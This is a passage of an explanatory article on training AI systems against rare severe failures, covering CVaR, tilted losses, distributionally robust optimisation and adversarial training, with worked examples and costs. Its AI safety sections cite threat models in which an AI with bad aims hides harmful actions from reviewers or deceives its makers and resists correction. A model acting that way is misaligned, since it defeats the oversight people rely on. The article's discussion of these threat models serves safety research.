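# Training AI for the worst cases: what protection against severe failures costs in average performance, and when it is worth it

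## What is the difference between training for the average and training for the worst cases?

Tail-sensitive training is a family of machine-learning methods that give bad outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would. Ordinary training weights every case equally and aims for the best average performance. The two approaches produce similar systems when all errors are about equally bad, but different ones when a few errors are far worse than the rest. For example, a medical assistant might answer almost every question well but recommend a lethal dose once in fifty thousand answers. Much of the mathematics comes from finance and insurance, where firms must hold money against rare large losses. AI safety researchers became interested because a powerful system might do irreversible damage.

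To train a system, developers first choose a loss, a number for how bad one outcome is, with higher numbers worse. For a classifier the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training then searches for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the system) that make the mean loss over n examples as small as possible:

mean loss = (1/n) × [loss(θ, x₁) + loss(θ, x₂) + … + loss(θ, xₙ)]

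An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent usually does this search. It takes a small batch of examples, calculates which slight change to the parameters would lower the batch's average loss, makes that change and moves on to the next batch.

In that sum, losses are interchangeable. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases with a loss of 100 adds 0.01 to the mean, so removing it lowers the mean exactly as much as cutting 0.01 from the loss on every case, and training will tend to do whichever is easier. The mean does respond to severity, since the same failure with a loss of a million would add 100. But many common losses have a ceiling, so a wrong label counts as 1 whether it confuses two breeds of dog or misses a tumour. Training also corrects only failures that appear in the training sample. If a failure occurs on one input in a million and developers train on 100,000 inputs, there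 is about a 90% chance that the sample never includes it, in which case it adds nothing to the training average, however large its loss. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research give this as a reason why rare failures stay uncorrected by default. They add that inputs can change after deployment, either because the setting shifts or somebody is trying to break the system.

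### Four summaries of the same losses

A system's loss distribution gives each possible loss and the share of cases in which it occurs, over some stated distribution of cases. Suppose two systems are run on the same 100 equally likely cases. System A's loss is 1 on 98 of the cases and 50 on each of the other two. System B's loss is 2 on 98 of the cases and 10 on each of the other two.

| Measure | System A | System B |
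|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.98 | 2.16 |
| Value at risk, α = 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 5% | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Maximum loss | 50 | 10 |

System A is better on the mean and value at risk, but system B is much better on conditional value at risk and maximum loss.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the tail, defined as the smallest number v such that at most a share α of cases have a loss above v. At α = 5%, A's five worst losses are 50, 50, 1, 1 and 1, and its VaR is the fifth, 1. Engineers who run large websites use the same measure when they report the response time that 99% of requests stay under. VaR's weakness is that it carries no information about losses beyond the edge. If A's two bad losses rose from 50 to 5,000, its VaR would still be 1. VaR can also jump when α changes. At α = 1%, it is 50 for A and 10 for B, which reverses their ranking, so anyone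 who reports VaR alone can choose α to make either one look better.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall in finance, is the mean loss within the worst α share of cases. Over the five worst cases, A's CVaR is (50 + 50 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 20.6 and B's is (10 + 10 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 5.2. If A's two losses of 50 were 5,000 instead, its CVaR would be 2,000.6. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the maximum loss. In this example, B has the lower CVaR when α is below 82%, and A does when α is above 82%. Developers can train on CVaR directly by using a reformulation that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000.

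Definitions of CVaR vary, and the choice matters when many cases have the same loss. Some define it as the mean of all losses above the VaR, which for A gives 50. Others include losses equal to the VaR, which for A gives the plain mean, 1.98, because every case has a loss of at least 1. Here, CVaR is the mean of the worst 5% of cases, including only as many of the cases tied at the VaR as are needed to fill that 5%.

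A more formal objection to VaR is based on four properties that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 for any sensible risk measure. They called a measure coherent if it has all four. If one system's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, its risk must not be lower (monotonicity). Adding a fixed loss to every case must raise the risk by that amount (translation invariance), and doubling every loss must double the risk (homogeneity). The risk of two systems together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

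VaR violates subadditivity, meaning that the VaR of a combined system can exceed the sum of its components' VaRs. Suppose a service relies on two independent models, each of which fails on 4% of days at a loss of 10. At α = 5%, each model has a VaR of 0, because failure is rarer than the cut-off. But the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 10. CVaR avoids this problem. It is 8 for each model and about 10.3 for the pair, well under the sum of 16. Some writers on insurance question whether subadditivity is always desirable, but its violation matters in practice for a company that approves components one at a time, because each component can look free of risk when the service is not.

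Maximum loss has the advantage of needing no probabilities, but it is meaningful only over a stated set of possibilities. *Minimizing worst case error* (Cook, 2020) describes a programmer who approximates the sine function with a polynomial and proves that the error stays below 10⁻⁸ for inputs from 0 to 2π. Outside that interval, the error can grow without limit. For A and B, the set is the 100 listed cases. For a chatbot that accepts any text, someone has to specify the set, and the value of any claim about the chatbot's worst case depends on what the set includes.

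### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether average performance is a reasonable target depends on how much harm a single bad action can do. Ziegler and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic, and high-stakes if catastrophic outcomes are possible. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Ziegler credits this division of the alignment problem to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory.

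In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A spelling corrector is one example. When users take up new slang, it does badly until the developers retrain it on what people are now typing, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The developers don't need to predict difficult inputs, because they can train on the ones that arrive.

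The formal version shows when this fails. Suppose the system makes T decisions, and training lags k decisions behind. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change total expected utility, assuming all later decisions are good. The aim is to finish within a constant times ρk√T of the utility that an aligned system, one that does what its developers want, would have reached. Four times as many decisions only double this gap, so the average shortfall per decision halves. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the whole amount at stake, and the bound guarantees nothing. Even when ρ is small, the bound is not proven for neural networks. The underlying theorem holds for convex losses, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks do not have such losses, and Christiano relies on heuristic reasons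 for expecting a similar bound.

He also does not equate low stakes with safety. Even if every big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days, things could still go badly wrong through a long series of steps that humans did not understand. The low-stakes assumption rules out sudden disasters, but the problem of knowing what to reward remains.

On this definition, the stakes depend on how a model is deployed rather than on the model itself. A language model that drafts emails for a person to read is in a low-stakes setting, but the same model is in a high-stakes setting if it can delete a hospital's records and their backups.

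For high-stakes settings, Ziegler and colleagues call for both a measure of average performance on the intended task and a definition of the catastrophic failure that the system must avoid. They assume that some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe during training but is impractical to run on every output afterwards. People might check tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* frames the problem more compactly, as estimating the probability that a catastrophe detector C fires on the output of a model M when inputs are drawn from a distribution D. The loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so the mean loss equals this probability. Because the probability is tiny, an ordinary sample may not contain a single catastrophe.

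In 2018 Christiano argued that average-case guarantees are not enough for powerful AI systems, because a catastrophic failure may do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain the system. A guarantee about average performance on the training distribution doesn't establish how the system will behave on new distributions, or on the small fraction of familiar inputs where it fails. So developers need some assurance that even those failures will never be too bad. A model that fails catastrophically on one output in 100 million would pass nearly any test, yet over 100 million outputs the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

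He separated benign failures, where a system meets something unfamiliar and does poorly, from malign ones, where it stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He wanted a model that never produces an output that a sufficiently capable overseer would diagnose as catastrophic, and he saw three approaches: adversarial training, formal verification (proving that no input causes bad behaviour) and transparency (looking inside the model). He thought the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present methods might prove impossible. Adversarial training can always miss something. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, testers will run out of time with many failures still undiscovered.

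One reader replied that all three techniques seemed to offer some extra safety but not a guarantee, and that verification would need far more queries to the model than training does. Christiano answered that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. The exchange leaves intact the strong case that an average is the wrong guarantee for irreversible failures, but whether a better guarantee is achievable remains speculative.

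### Reasons for assuming the worst

People urge worst-case thinking for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the Redwood study, distinguished several that he thought his colleagues were confusing, and admitted he had confused two of them himself.

The strongest reason to plan for the worst case is that someone or something is optimising against you. If an AI system with bad aims has to get its actions past ten human reviewers, it will look for a harmful action they miss, so it doesn't help that most possible actions are harmless. The problem is different when nothing is working against you but most of the options are bad. Shlegeris says gradient descent is not trying to produce a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could find. If half were dangerous, there would be a 50% chance of avoiding one. He also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's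 more general point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

His other reasons concern where to spend effort. Cryptographers assume that every message has an eavesdropper, although most don't, because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still do the most good by preparing for scenarios where it could be narrowly avoided. A hundred improbable mishaps, such as an infiltrator among the people who label training data, may together deserve attention even if none does alone.

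In *My research methodology*, Christiano takes the cryptographers' approach, looking for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in a model deceiving its makers and resisting correction. He uses this standard to judge ideas before anyone builds them, so a researcher could adopt it and still train every model on mean loss. Only some of Shlegeris's reasons are therefore reasons to change a training objective, and the clearest is the presence of an adversary. When an indifferent process could produce many bad outcomes, the appropriate response is to estimate the probability distribution over outcomes rather than focus on the worst one.

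A commenter on Shlegeris's essay, whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions, argued that in machine learning they usually make a problem impossible, because no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems (the no-free-lunch theorem). One can assume the worst about a particular feature of the environment, but then one has to choose the feature. The same commenter expected Redwood's attempt at full adversarial robustness to fail with current techniques, and the later paper reported that failures remained, though they were harder to find. Someone replied that good predictions in the worst case are out of reach, but that the more modest goal of doing nearly as well as the best available alternative may be achievable.

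Others disagreed about whether optimizing for the worst case is easy or hard. Finding the system with the lowest maximum loss can be simple, because one bad case determines the maximum. Finding a system with an acceptable maximum loss is harder than finding one with an acceptable mean, since the mean can never exceed the maximum. The system with the lowest maximum may also be useless. For example, a system C with a loss of 9 in each of the 100 cases would have a lower maximum loss than A or B, but its mean loss would be more than four times theirs. Its CVaR at α = 5% would be 9, compared with 5.2 for B, which is one reason to prefer a tail average to a pure maximum.

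In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) criticizes the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which he says replaces risk analysis with speculation. This criticism applies to using the maximum loss over a set of imagined cases. It is much weaker against CVaR, which keeps the probabilities and averages the losses in the worst tail. A commenter who defended the security mindset in reply to Shlegeris took a position close to Schneier's, arguing for giving each case a realistic probability while remembering that an intelligent opponent can make an unlikely event likely.

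### What protection can cost

Protection against severe failures sometimes requires no sacrifice. A system with a loss of 2 in 98 cases and 50 in the other two is worse than B on the tail and no better anywhere else, so replacing it with B loses no performance. Developers have to give something up only on the trade-off frontier, where neither average nor tail performance can improve without harming the other. There, protection can lower average performance, require more compute or make the system less useful.

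Moving from A to B raises the mean loss by 0.18, or about 9%, and lowers CVaR at α = 5% by 15.4.

The Redwood experiment illustrates the other two. Ziegler and colleagues had a language model continue short stories, and trained a classifier, set to be very cautious, to reject any continuation that injured a character. Human judges preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality, so average performance barely changed. But the filter rejected 50–60% of the drafts during sampling, so the generator had to write 2 to 2.5 drafts on average for each one it delivered. This takes extra compute whenever the system runs, in addition to the labour of collecting several thousand hand-written adversarial examples.

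The filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. The reader hardly noticed in this experiment, because the generator could try again and one harmless sentence was about as good as another. But if a filter wrongly blocks the answer to a medical question, the person who asked has no substitute for it.

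## How do tail-sensitive training objectives work?

Redwood's filter left the story generator as it was and rejected bad drafts afterwards. Developers can also change the training itself, so that the system produces fewer severe failures in the first place. For each case in a batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss on that case would change with each parameter. An ordinary training step gives each of the n gradients a weight of 1/n. Tail-sensitive training gives larger weights w to the cases with high losses:

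change in θ = −(step size) × [w₁ × gradient₁ + w₂ × gradient₂ + … + wₙ × gradientₙ]

The main objectives differ in how they set these weights and how large a weight one case can get. Adversarial training also changes the cases themselves.

### Conditional value at risk

CVaR looks awkward to train on. To average the worst 5% of cases, a program must first know which cases those are, and the list changes as the parameters change. Rockafellar and Uryasev's reformulation replaces the list with one extra number, a trial threshold η:

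CVaR = minimum over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α }

Here L is the loss, E is the mean over all cases, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Suppose α = 5% and system A has a loss of 1 on 98 cases and 50 on the other two. If η = 1, only the two severe cases exceed the threshold, each by 49. The mean excess over all 100 cases is 0.98, so the formula gives 1 + 0.98/0.05 = 20.6, which is also the average of the five worst losses. Other thresholds give higher values: 39.6 at η = 0, 26 at η = 10 and 50 at η = 50.

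Raising η slightly increases the first term and reduces the second. The reduction is larger while more than a share α of the cases lie above η, so the minimum is at the VaR. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) points out another advantage, which is that once η is fixed, the objective is again an ordinary mean over cases, and the cases affect each other only through η.

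A case with a loss below η has no gradient, because it contributes zero to the formula and still does after a slight change in the parameters. Each case above η has a weight of 1/(αn) instead of the usual 1/n. In a batch of 100 at α = 5%, the system learns from about five cases, each with a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/100.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a training procedure for systems that predict quantities such as travel times and then choose a route or a schedule. For each batch, the program calculates every loss L, sets η to the loss at which the worst share α begins, weights the gradients and updates the parameters. With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in a case's loss can move it in or out of the tail, so they use a smooth one, with weights proportional to 1/(1 + exp(−β(L − η))). This expression is close to 0 for losses well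 below η, ½ at η and close to 1 well above it, and a larger β makes the cut-off sharper. At α = 5%, the smoothed objective exceeds the true CVaR by at most about 4/β. The reweighting itself takes very little computing time.

The parameter α sets the fraction of worst cases that training focuses on. A smaller α concentrates training on more severe cases but leaves fewer of them to learn from. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, notes that only about αn of n records carry information about the tail. At α = 1%, that is roughly 1,000 of 100,000 training examples, which makes the gradients noisy.

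CVaR training can also distort the probabilities that a system reports. Löhr and colleagues consider a classifier choosing between two labels whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. It is trained on the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. To minimize the mean loss, it should report the true probabilities. But if η is 0.5, losses below 0.5 count as zero, and the classifier does best by reporting about 61% and 39%. Lowering the first probability to 61% adds no penalty, while raising the second to 39% reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.93 when the less likely label is correct. The mean log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59. This hedging may be sensible if the system acts on its own predictions, but a doctor who took 39% as a patient's real chance of having a disease would overestimate it by almost a factor of two.

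### CVaR as a contest with an adversary

A second formula, called the dual, gives the same number. Imagine an adversary who can change how much each case counts and wants to make the mean loss as high as possible, but can't give any case more than 1/α times its ordinary weight:

CVaR = maximum over q of { q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₙLₙ }

where each weight q lies between 0 and 1/(αn), and the weights sum to 1. For system A at α = 5%, the cap is 0.2 per case. The adversary puts 0.2 on each of the two severe cases, which contributes 20, and has to put the remaining 0.6 on cases with a loss of 1. The total is again 20.6.

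The dual shows that CVaR protects against changes in who uses the system as well as against bad luck. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. If a medical assistant has an acceptable CVaR at α = 5%, its average performance is acceptable for every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients, including groups that nobody has defined.

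### Mixing the mean with the tail

Pure CVaR gives no weight to the cases outside the tail. A developer who wants something milder could raise α, but at α = 90% training merely ignores the best tenth of cases and gives the rest 1.11 times their ordinary weight. A better option is to keep α small and mix CVaR with the mean:

(1 − ε) × mean + ε × CVaR

The weight ε runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, which is pure CVaR. Each training step adds 1 − ε times the ordinary gradient to ε times the CVaR gradient. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that the mixture also corresponds to an adversary that reweights cases but must leave each one at least 1 − ε of its ordinary weight. With ε = 10% and α = 5%, cases outside the tail keep 0.9 times their ordinary weight, and cases inside it get 2.9 times.

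On this mixture, system A scores 3.84. System B, which has a loss of 2 on 98 cases and 10 on the other two, scores 2.46. B's mean loss is 0.18 higher than A's, but its CVaR is 15.4 lower, so B scores better for any ε above about 1.2%.

To choose ε, developers have to decide how much average loss they would accept for a given reduction in tail loss. They may find it easier to set a limit c on the tail and ask for the best average within it:

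minimize the mean, subject to CVaR ≤ c

With a limit of 10, only B qualifies, while with a limit of 25, both do and A is chosen for its better mean. Training usually adds a penalty, λ × (CVaR − c), to the mean. After each update, the program raises λ if CVaR is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if CVaR is below the limit. If λ settles, the objective is equivalent to the mixture with ε = λ/(1 + λ). If no attainable system meets the limit, λ keeps growing and training approaches pure CVaR.

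A limit on CVaR can favor a system that would never have the lowest mixed score. Suppose system D has a loss of 1.4 on 98 cases and 35 on the other two, so its mean is 2.07 and its CVaR is 14.8. With a limit of 15, D is the best choice, because A breaks the limit and B has a higher mean. But for every ε, either A or B has a lower mixed score than D. The penalty method has the same weakness and may alternate between A and B without reaching D.

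### Exponential tilting

CVaR treats all losses above the threshold alike, so a case with a loss of 5,000 gets the same weight as one with a loss of 50. The tilted loss has no threshold, and its weights keep rising with the loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log E[exp(tL)]

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies this objective as a general replacement for the mean. As the parameter t approaches 0, the tilted loss approaches the mean, and as t grows, it approaches the maximum loss. A negative t reduces the influence of high losses, which helps when they come from corrupted data. At t = 0.1, the tilted loss is about 14.0 for A and 2.2 for B.

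In the training step, each case gets a weight proportional to exp(tL). A's two severe cases account for 2% of the weight in ordinary training and 73% at t = 0.1. B's two severe cases account for only about 4%, because a loss of 10 is fairly close to a loss of 2. Each severe case in A has about 37 times its ordinary weight, compared with a cap of 20 times under CVaR at α = 5%. A single mislabelled example with a very high loss can therefore dominate the training step.

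The right value of t also depends on the units of the loss. If every loss in A doubled, its CVaR would double too, but its tilted loss at t = 0.1 would rise from 14.0 to 60.9. The tilted loss therefore lacks homogeneity, a property that coherent risk measures must have. Decision theorists have studied the tilted loss since 1972 under the name entropic risk, as *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes.

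When t is large, the curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t, so training requires smaller steps. Li and colleagues report that their solvers took two to three times as long as ordinary training in all their case studies. Their theory covers relatively simple models, such as linear and logistic regression, but they also tried the method on neural networks.

### Distributionally robust optimization

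In CVaR's dual, the adversary faces one particular restriction, the cap on weights. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), developers choose a whole set of probability distributions, and train for the one on which the system does worst:

minimum over θ of { maximum over Q in the set of E_Q[L] }

E_Q is the mean when cases come from the distribution Q. If real conditions match any distribution in the set, the system's expected loss will be no higher than this maximum.

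In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. DRO is a compromise between trusting one estimated distribution and preparing for the single worst outcome regardless of its probability. They also explain that, under a technical condition, any coherent risk measure is a worst-case mean over some set of distributions, so choosing a coherent measure amounts to choosing a set. The tilted loss has a slightly different adversary, which may pick any reweighting but incurs a penalty that grows with the reweighting's distance from the original distribution.

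Many DRO methods use the set of all distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of such distances that includes the chi-squared divergence, which is half the mean of (Q/P − 1)², where Q/P is a case's new weight divided by its old one. At ρ = 0.5, the adversary can raise the share of severe cases from 2% to 16%, which raises A's mean loss from 1.98 to 8.84 but B's only from 2.16 to 3.28. Training alternates between finding the worst weights for the current losses and updating the parameters with those weights.

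For this distance and a small ρ, the worst-case mean is the ordinary mean plus √(2ρ × variance of the losses). Gotoh and colleagues use results like this to argue that DRO is always a trade-off between average performance and sensitivity to errors in the assumed distribution. The shape of the set determines which kind of sensitivity counts:

- With the chi-squared divergence, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses.
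- If the adversary can move a fixed amount of probability between any two cases, it is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest loss.
- With the mean–CVaR mixture, it is proportional to the gap between CVaR and the mean.
- With a CVaR objective whose α is just below 100%, it is proportional to the gap between the mean and the lowest loss, so it depends on the good cases rather than the bad ones.

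Training can therefore make a system more robust by one of these measures and less robust by another, so readers learn little from being told that developers used DRO unless the developers also state the uncertainty set.

Nobody has a general rule for choosing ρ, which Duchi and Namkoong call an open question. They suggest two rough methods. Developers can split the data into five groups by the value to be predicted, train with several values of ρ, and keep the one that does best on the worst group's held-out data. If they have a small sample from a group known to be difficult, they can tune ρ on that sample instead. Some researchers choose ρ so that the set is just large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. Gotoh and colleagues object that this convention has no particular connection to good performance, and recommend plotting average loss against sensitivity for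 a range of ρ values.

In all these methods except Scarf's, the adversary only reweights cases that are already in the data, so it can't add weight to a failure that never occurred in training. Another kind of DRO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Its adversary can therefore create inputs that are not in the data, but Duchi and Namkoong note that this makes the problem hard to solve except in special cases.

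### Named groups

A general DRO set can include implausible distributions. The adversary might, for instance, gather the strangest 1% of images in a dataset, although no real population looks like that. In group DRO, developers name the groups they care about, and the adversary can only change how common each group is. Its best move is always to put all the weight on the group with the highest mean loss:

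minimum over θ of { maximum over groups g of E[L | g] }

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies group DRO to errors that come from misleading shortcuts. One of its datasets has 4,795 training photographs of birds, with waterbirds usually in front of water and landbirds usually in front of land, so a classifier can get a low mean loss by relying on the background. Crossing the two kinds of bird with the two backgrounds gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 photographs, which make up about 1% of an ordinary average but can determine the whole objective in group DRO.

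A common training method keeps one weight per group. After each batch, the program multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and uses them to update the model's parameters. Developers must label every training example with its group, but the finished system runs without group labels. Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves all groups with a training loss near zero, so reweighting them has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO made little difference unless they stopped training early or penalized large parameters.

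In basic group DRO, only the choice of groups controls how strongly training focuses on the worst cases. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) add another control in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, a theoretical study of a single artificial neuron. They subtract a penalty, with strength ν, when the adversary's group weights are uneven. With ν = 0, only the worst group counts. With a very large ν, all groups count equally, so a small group still counts for more than its share of the data.

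Group DRO protects group averages, so it can miss rare failures inside a group. Suppose system A's 100 cases form two groups of 50. If each group contains one severe case, both means are 1.98, and the worst-group loss equals the overall mean. If one group contains both severe cases, the worst-group loss is only 2.96. It reaches 10.8 if developers happen to define a group of ten cases that contains both.

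CVaR needs no group labels, because the tail consists of whichever cases the current system does worst on. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's mean loss can exceed the CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong give two examples, in estimating a mean and in linear regression, where CVaR training approaches the worst-group solution as α shrinks to zero. But the tail may consist of mislabelled or impossible cases that no developer would have chosen to protect.

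### Perturbed inputs

In adversarial training, the adversary changes the inputs:

minimum over θ of E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is a training input, δ is a change to it and S is the set of allowed changes. For images, S might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than 1%. Kuhn and colleagues describe adversarial examples as existing data points perturbed to mislead a model. An image classifier might have a low loss on every photograph in the dataset but a high loss on slightly altered copies, and no reweighting of the originals would reveal this.

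Each training step begins with a search for a high-loss version of a real input. The program calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back inside S if it falls outside. After several rounds, it updates the parameters on the altered input. With ten rounds of search, a training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers can adjust the size of S and the effort put into the search.

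The search may miss the worst δ, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. The protection also depends heavily on the set S, so a classifier that withstands 1% changes to pixels may still fail on a photograph taken in fog. Text has no obvious equivalent of a 1% change, so developers rely on people or other models to write difficult inputs, as Redwood did with its hand-written stories.

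Adversarial training takes the worst case only around each input and then averages over inputs, although people often call it worst-case training. A system that fails on 2% of inputs and is completely robust on the rest can still have a low adversarial loss. Developers who also want protection against failures concentrated in a few inputs can replace the average over inputs with CVaR.

### The tail of what?

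"The worst 5% of cases" is ambiguous for a system whose answers vary. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The worst 5% could mean the worst prompts, the worst answers to each prompt, or the worst answers overall. This distinction doesn't affect the mean, because averaging within prompts and then across them gives the same result as averaging everything at once.

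Mandi and colleagues compare two of these possibilities. For the joint tail, they pool all outcomes and apply a single threshold. For the per-instance tail, they apply a separate threshold in each situation and average the resulting CVaRs. They prove that the joint CVaR is never lower than the average per-instance CVaR. This is because each situation can use the threshold that minimizes its own value in the CVaR formula, and a single shared threshold can't produce a lower average. The two are equal if the outcomes have the same distribution in every situation.

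Their paper is about routes and schedules rather than language models, but the proof applies to any loss. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and 2% of all answers have a loss of 50 while the rest have a loss of 1. The severe answers could be spread evenly, two per prompt, or they could be all the answers to just two prompts.

| Measure (α = 5%) | Two severe answers for every prompt | Two prompts that always go wrong |
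|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| CVaR within each prompt, then averaged | 20.6 | 1.98 |
| CVaR over prompts, using each prompt's mean loss | 1.98 | 20.6 |
| CVaR over all answers jointly | 20.6 | 20.6 |

Averaging the per-prompt tails misses prompts on which the model always fails, and looking for the prompts with the worst mean loss misses occasional bad answers to ordinary prompts. The joint tail includes both kinds of failure. Mandi and colleagues recommend the joint tail for anyone who faces a stream of cases, and it is also easier to estimate. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, sees only one set of travel times each morning, and so can't calculate a tail for that morning without a model of what else could have happened. Language-model developers can sample the same prompt many times, so they can use either tail. The per-prompt tail may suit them if they want more consistent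 answers.

The joint tail uses one threshold, so it can fill up with situations in which every option is bad. Mandi and colleagues therefore measure regret, the difference between the loss from a decision and the loss from the best decision available at the time. In one of their examples, route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the other 10%, when a tunnel is open. At α = 10%, the CVaR of travel time is 30 minutes for A and 40 for B, so A looks better. But the CVaR of regret is 25 minutes for A, which misses the tunnel, and 10 for B, so B looks better on that measure. Regret better measures how well the system chose, although the passenger experiences the raw loss. If a patient has an untreatable illness, the outcome is bad even with the best medical advice, and training on the raw loss would put effort into a case the system can't improve.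 However, calculating regret requires knowing the best available outcome, which is rarely possible for open-ended questions.

The unit can also be a whole deployment. The medical assistant recommends a lethal dose once in fifty thousand answers. If the loss is 1 for a lethal recommendation and 0 otherwise, its CVaR over single answers at α = 5% is 0.0004. If each hospital asks it 100,000 questions and failures are independent, about 86% of hospitals will receive at least one lethal recommendation. With a loss of 1 for each of those hospitals and 0 for the rest, the CVaR over hospitals at the same α is 1, the highest possible value. If the failures instead all come from one rare drug that only a few hospitals use, far fewer hospitals will be affected, but those few will be affected repeatedly. Tails over deployments are often closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest to train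 on, because 100,000 answers provide only one data point.

### The objectives compared

| Objective | Protection offered | Information needed | Severity knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–CVaR mixture | Lower losses in the worst α share, with some weight on every case | Loss on each case | ε (higher is more severe) and α |
| Mean with a limit on CVaR | Tail loss of at most c on the training data, if attainable | Loss on each case and an acceptable limit | c (lower is more severe) and α |
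| CVaR | Lower mean loss in the worst α share, and so in any subpopulation at least that large | Loss on each case | α (lower is more severe) |
| Tilted loss | Lower high losses, with most weight on the highest | Loss on each case, in meaningful units | t (higher is more severe) |
| DRO within a distance of the data | Lower mean loss under any distribution in the set | Loss on each case and a choice of distance | ρ (higher is more severe) |
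| Group DRO | Lower mean loss in the worst named group | A group label for each training case | Choice of groups, and ν if used (lower is more severe) |
| Adversarial training | Lower loss on the worst changes that the search finds | A set of allowed changes and a way to search it | Size of the set and search effort |

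## How much average performance does tail-sensitive training cost classifiers and controllers?

All of these objectives can lower average performance. Some of the measured loss is unavoidable, because no system could do better on the tail without doing worse on average. The rest comes from poor training methods, which produce systems that fall short of the best achievable trade-off. It is harder to show that a loss is unavoidable, which takes a proof covering every possible system, than to show that it was avoidable, which takes only one later system that does better on both the tail and the average. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

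### Why robust classifiers can lose accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem and proved that the loss of average accuracy is unavoidable in it. In a version with specific numbers, each case has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each consisting of 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the noise in the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so the sign of the average is right in 99.87% of cases. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

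Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. If the label is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their average from about 0.03 to about −0.03. A classifier that uses this average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so such a small change can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but its ordinary accuracy is almost five percentage points lower than that of the classifier that uses the average.

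No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features point to −1. Without an attack, the label is almost certainly −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Under attack, the label is probably +1 and the strong feature is right, as it is in 95% of cases. The inputs are identical, so the classifier can be right in only one of these situations. Because 95 is 19 times 5, accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because this limit holds even if the classifier's designers know the true probabilities.

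Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a condition that applies beyond invented examples. For any classifier,

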